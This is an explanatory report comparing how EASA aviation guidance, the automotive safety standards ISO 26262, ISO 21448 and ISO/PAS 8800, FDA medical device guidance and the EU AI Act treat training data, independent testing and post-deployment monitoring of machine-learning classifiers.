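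### Monitoring and tools

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities could ask how a developer will detect and manage falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA didn't specify what share of a classifier's mistakes a monitor should catch. It did say that simply placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and that the person needs training, alerts and a workable way to override the system. This is sensible because reviewers easily defer to a machine.

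EASA also says that an AI tool aviation companies use in their own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This principle would be useful for programs that search for wrong labels. If reviewers check only the labels that the program flags, nobody has verified the rest. By this reasoning, a developer who relies on the unflagged labels being correct should have to show how many wrong labels the program misses.

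### From guidance to aviation rules

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. It published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The terms of reference for this work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, start from the 2024 concept paper and list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, on subjects from airworthiness to ground handling.

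Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as technology-independent. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, they cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A landing system that displays guidance to a pilot would probably be covered, but one that landed an aircraft without supervision would not. EASA (2026) explores more advanced automation in a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026.

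NPA 2025-07 is still a draft. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) said that EASA would issue this second proposal in 2026, but EASA had not done so as of September.

Developers are also waiting for a technical standard that EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, is writing with the American organisation SAE International. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. The two organisations hope that authorities will accept it as a means of compliance, which would let developers show that they meet the rules by following it.

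The publication date has slipped repeatedly. In an announcement by EUROCAE (2024), an SAE director expected the committee to finish the document in 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) set a target of June 2026, which EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved to the third quarter of 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The target for supporting information and a document on use cases is June 2027.

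The delay affects EASA's proposal too, because NPA 2025-07 refers to the draft standard. Developers know what EASA wants them to show but don't yet have an agreed way to show it.

AIA, a trade association for American aerospace manufacturers, wants regulators to use existing industry standards and start new rulemaking only when necessary. It also wants them to be able to recognise each other's safety findings, which seems reasonable, since repeating the same stability analysis for two authorities would add little safety. The argument for relying on existing standards is less convincing for training data. Conventional software standards are for checking whether code meets its requirements, and a training program can meet all of its requirements while learning from wrong labels.

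### Splitting a safety requirement in a car

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, covers harm caused by malfunctions. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. The standard also has numerical targets, such as fewer than one failure in 100 million hours at level D, but these apply to random hardware failures, not to software mistakes.

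Developers can split a level D requirement between two elements, for instance by giving each a requirement at level B. Each element must be able to meet the original requirement on its own, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Developers must therefore analyse whether one cause could make both fail or a failure in one could spread to the other.

Shared training data can undermine this independence. Suppose a car has to brake for pedestrians, and the developer splits the requirement between a network that uses camera images and one that uses lidar. Annotators mark people in the lidar data, and a program transfers the marks to the camera images. If the annotators overlook people sitting on the ground, both networks learn to ignore them, even though the sensors, processors and code are separate.

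ISO developed the standard with conventional software in mind, so an analysis could cover power supplies, processors and code but leave out the source of the labels. Developers should also include the labels, the annotators' instructions and any pretrained model.

### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. In the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, the sensors worked but the design didn't account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

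Under this standard, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They try to make the known hazardous scenarios safer and to discover the unknown ones, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A gap in the training data may stay unknown until a test or an accident reveals it, so developers are expected to keep looking for new hazards after the vehicle is on sale.

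ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard but has to convert into one or withdraw within six years. Developers who follow it specify what a data set must contain and analyse how its shortcomings could lead to harm. They then check the finished data against the specification and maintain it after release. They also have to present a structured argument, with evidence, that the AI system is safe enough.

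ISO/PAS 8800 covers training data in much more detail than the other two documents, so it could help developers notice the shared lidar labels. But developers derive the detailed safety requirements for each system themselves. All three documents are voluntary, though customers may require them by contract and courts may treat them as evidence of good practice.

### Medical devices and planned updates

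In the United States, a manufacturer needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most medical devices that use AI. The FDA's guidance on how to obtain it is not binding. In 2021, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One principle is that training and test sets should be independent, and developers should consider the patient, the clinical site and how the data was acquired as possible sources of dependence. This principle is more specific than EASA's rule against shared items, because it covers two different scans of the same patient.

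In January 2025, the FDA published a longer draft guidance document covering the whole life of an AI-enabled device. It recommends that manufacturers describe where their data came from, how they established the correct answers, and how well the device works for different groups of patients. It also discusses plans for monitoring the device's performance in use.

Retraining is a particular problem for regulators because the device hospitals use may no longer be the one the FDA examined. Under a law passed in 2022, the FDA can authorise certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In its December 2024 guidance on such plans for AI, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make these changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

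A manufacturer might plan to retrain a breast-screening classifier on images from new scanners and release it only if it finds enough of the cancers in a protected test set. If the manufacturer tries many versions on the same set, a weak one may pass by luck, so a good plan should limit the number of attempts or require new test data.

An update could also pass a test of average performance and still change many patients' results, so the plan could require clinicians to examine the scans on which the old and new versions disagree.

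### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, a binding regulation, requires the training, validation and test sets for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Providers must also check the data for gaps and possible biases. The European Commission's 2021 draft lacked the words "to the best extent possible", and critics objected that no large data set could be free of errors. The final wording is more realistic, but it leaves unclear how much checking is enough.

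Article 15 requires a system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and the provider must state its level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, so the Act covers both accidental and deliberate errors in training data. Under other articles, providers must test the system against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand, and collect data on its performance after sale.

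Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set dates of August 2026 and August 2027 for high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the supporting technical standards weren't ready. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by certain EU laws.

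The EU must take the Act's data and accuracy duties into account when it writes rules for aircraft and cars, but the Act doesn't apply those duties to these sectors directly. NPA 2025-07 is part of that process for aviation. The 2024 text applies the duties directly to medical devices that need an independent conformity assessment.

### How the rules compare

The table leaves out NPA 2025-07 and ED-324, which are still drafts.

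| Rules and status | Training data | Independent testing | Monitoring in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA (guidance) | Must meet written quality requirements and be traceable | Separate test set with no shared items | Ways to detect falling performance and changes in the data |
| ISO 26262 (voluntary standard) | No specific requirements | Independent review at higher levels, but no rule on test sets | Watch for safety problems in the field |
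| ISO 21448 (voluntary standard) | Gaps can be a cause of hazards | Search for unknown hazardous scenarios | Watch for new hazards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary specification) | Specify, analyse, check and maintain data sets | Test the AI system against its safety requirements | Maintain evidence of safety after release |
| FDA (guidance, some of it published as a draft) | Describe its sources and how people established the correct answers | Keep patients, sites and data acquisition independent | Plan for monitoring and updates |
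| EU AI Act (binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028) | Representative and as free of errors as possible | Test against thresholds set beforehand | Collect and analyse performance data |

### Why there is no numerical limit

None of the rules in the table appears to set a numerical limit on how much a classifier may depend on particular training examples. EASA comes closest with LM-11, but leaves the acceptable level to the developer. Its general reason for flexibility is that the effort should match the risk and how much people rely on the system. A program that sorts maintenance reports shouldn't need the same evidence as one that guides a landing.

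A single numerical limit would also have technical drawbacks. Almost any classifier would fail a rule that no single training example may change any answer, since some case usually lies close to the decision boundary. If the limit applied only to cases in the test set, developers could meet it by leaving out rare cases, which are most likely to depend on a few examples. They could also train the network to ignore rare examples, which would make it more stable but less accurate.

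But if developers are completely free to choose their own measures, an authority will struggle to compare two systems, and a developer can choose a measure that hides dependence on particular training examples. A regulator could instead require a standard measurement without setting a pass mark. For example, developers could retrain without the data from each airport, hospital or annotator in turn and report the largest share of test answers that changed, alongside the share that changes when they alter only the random seed.
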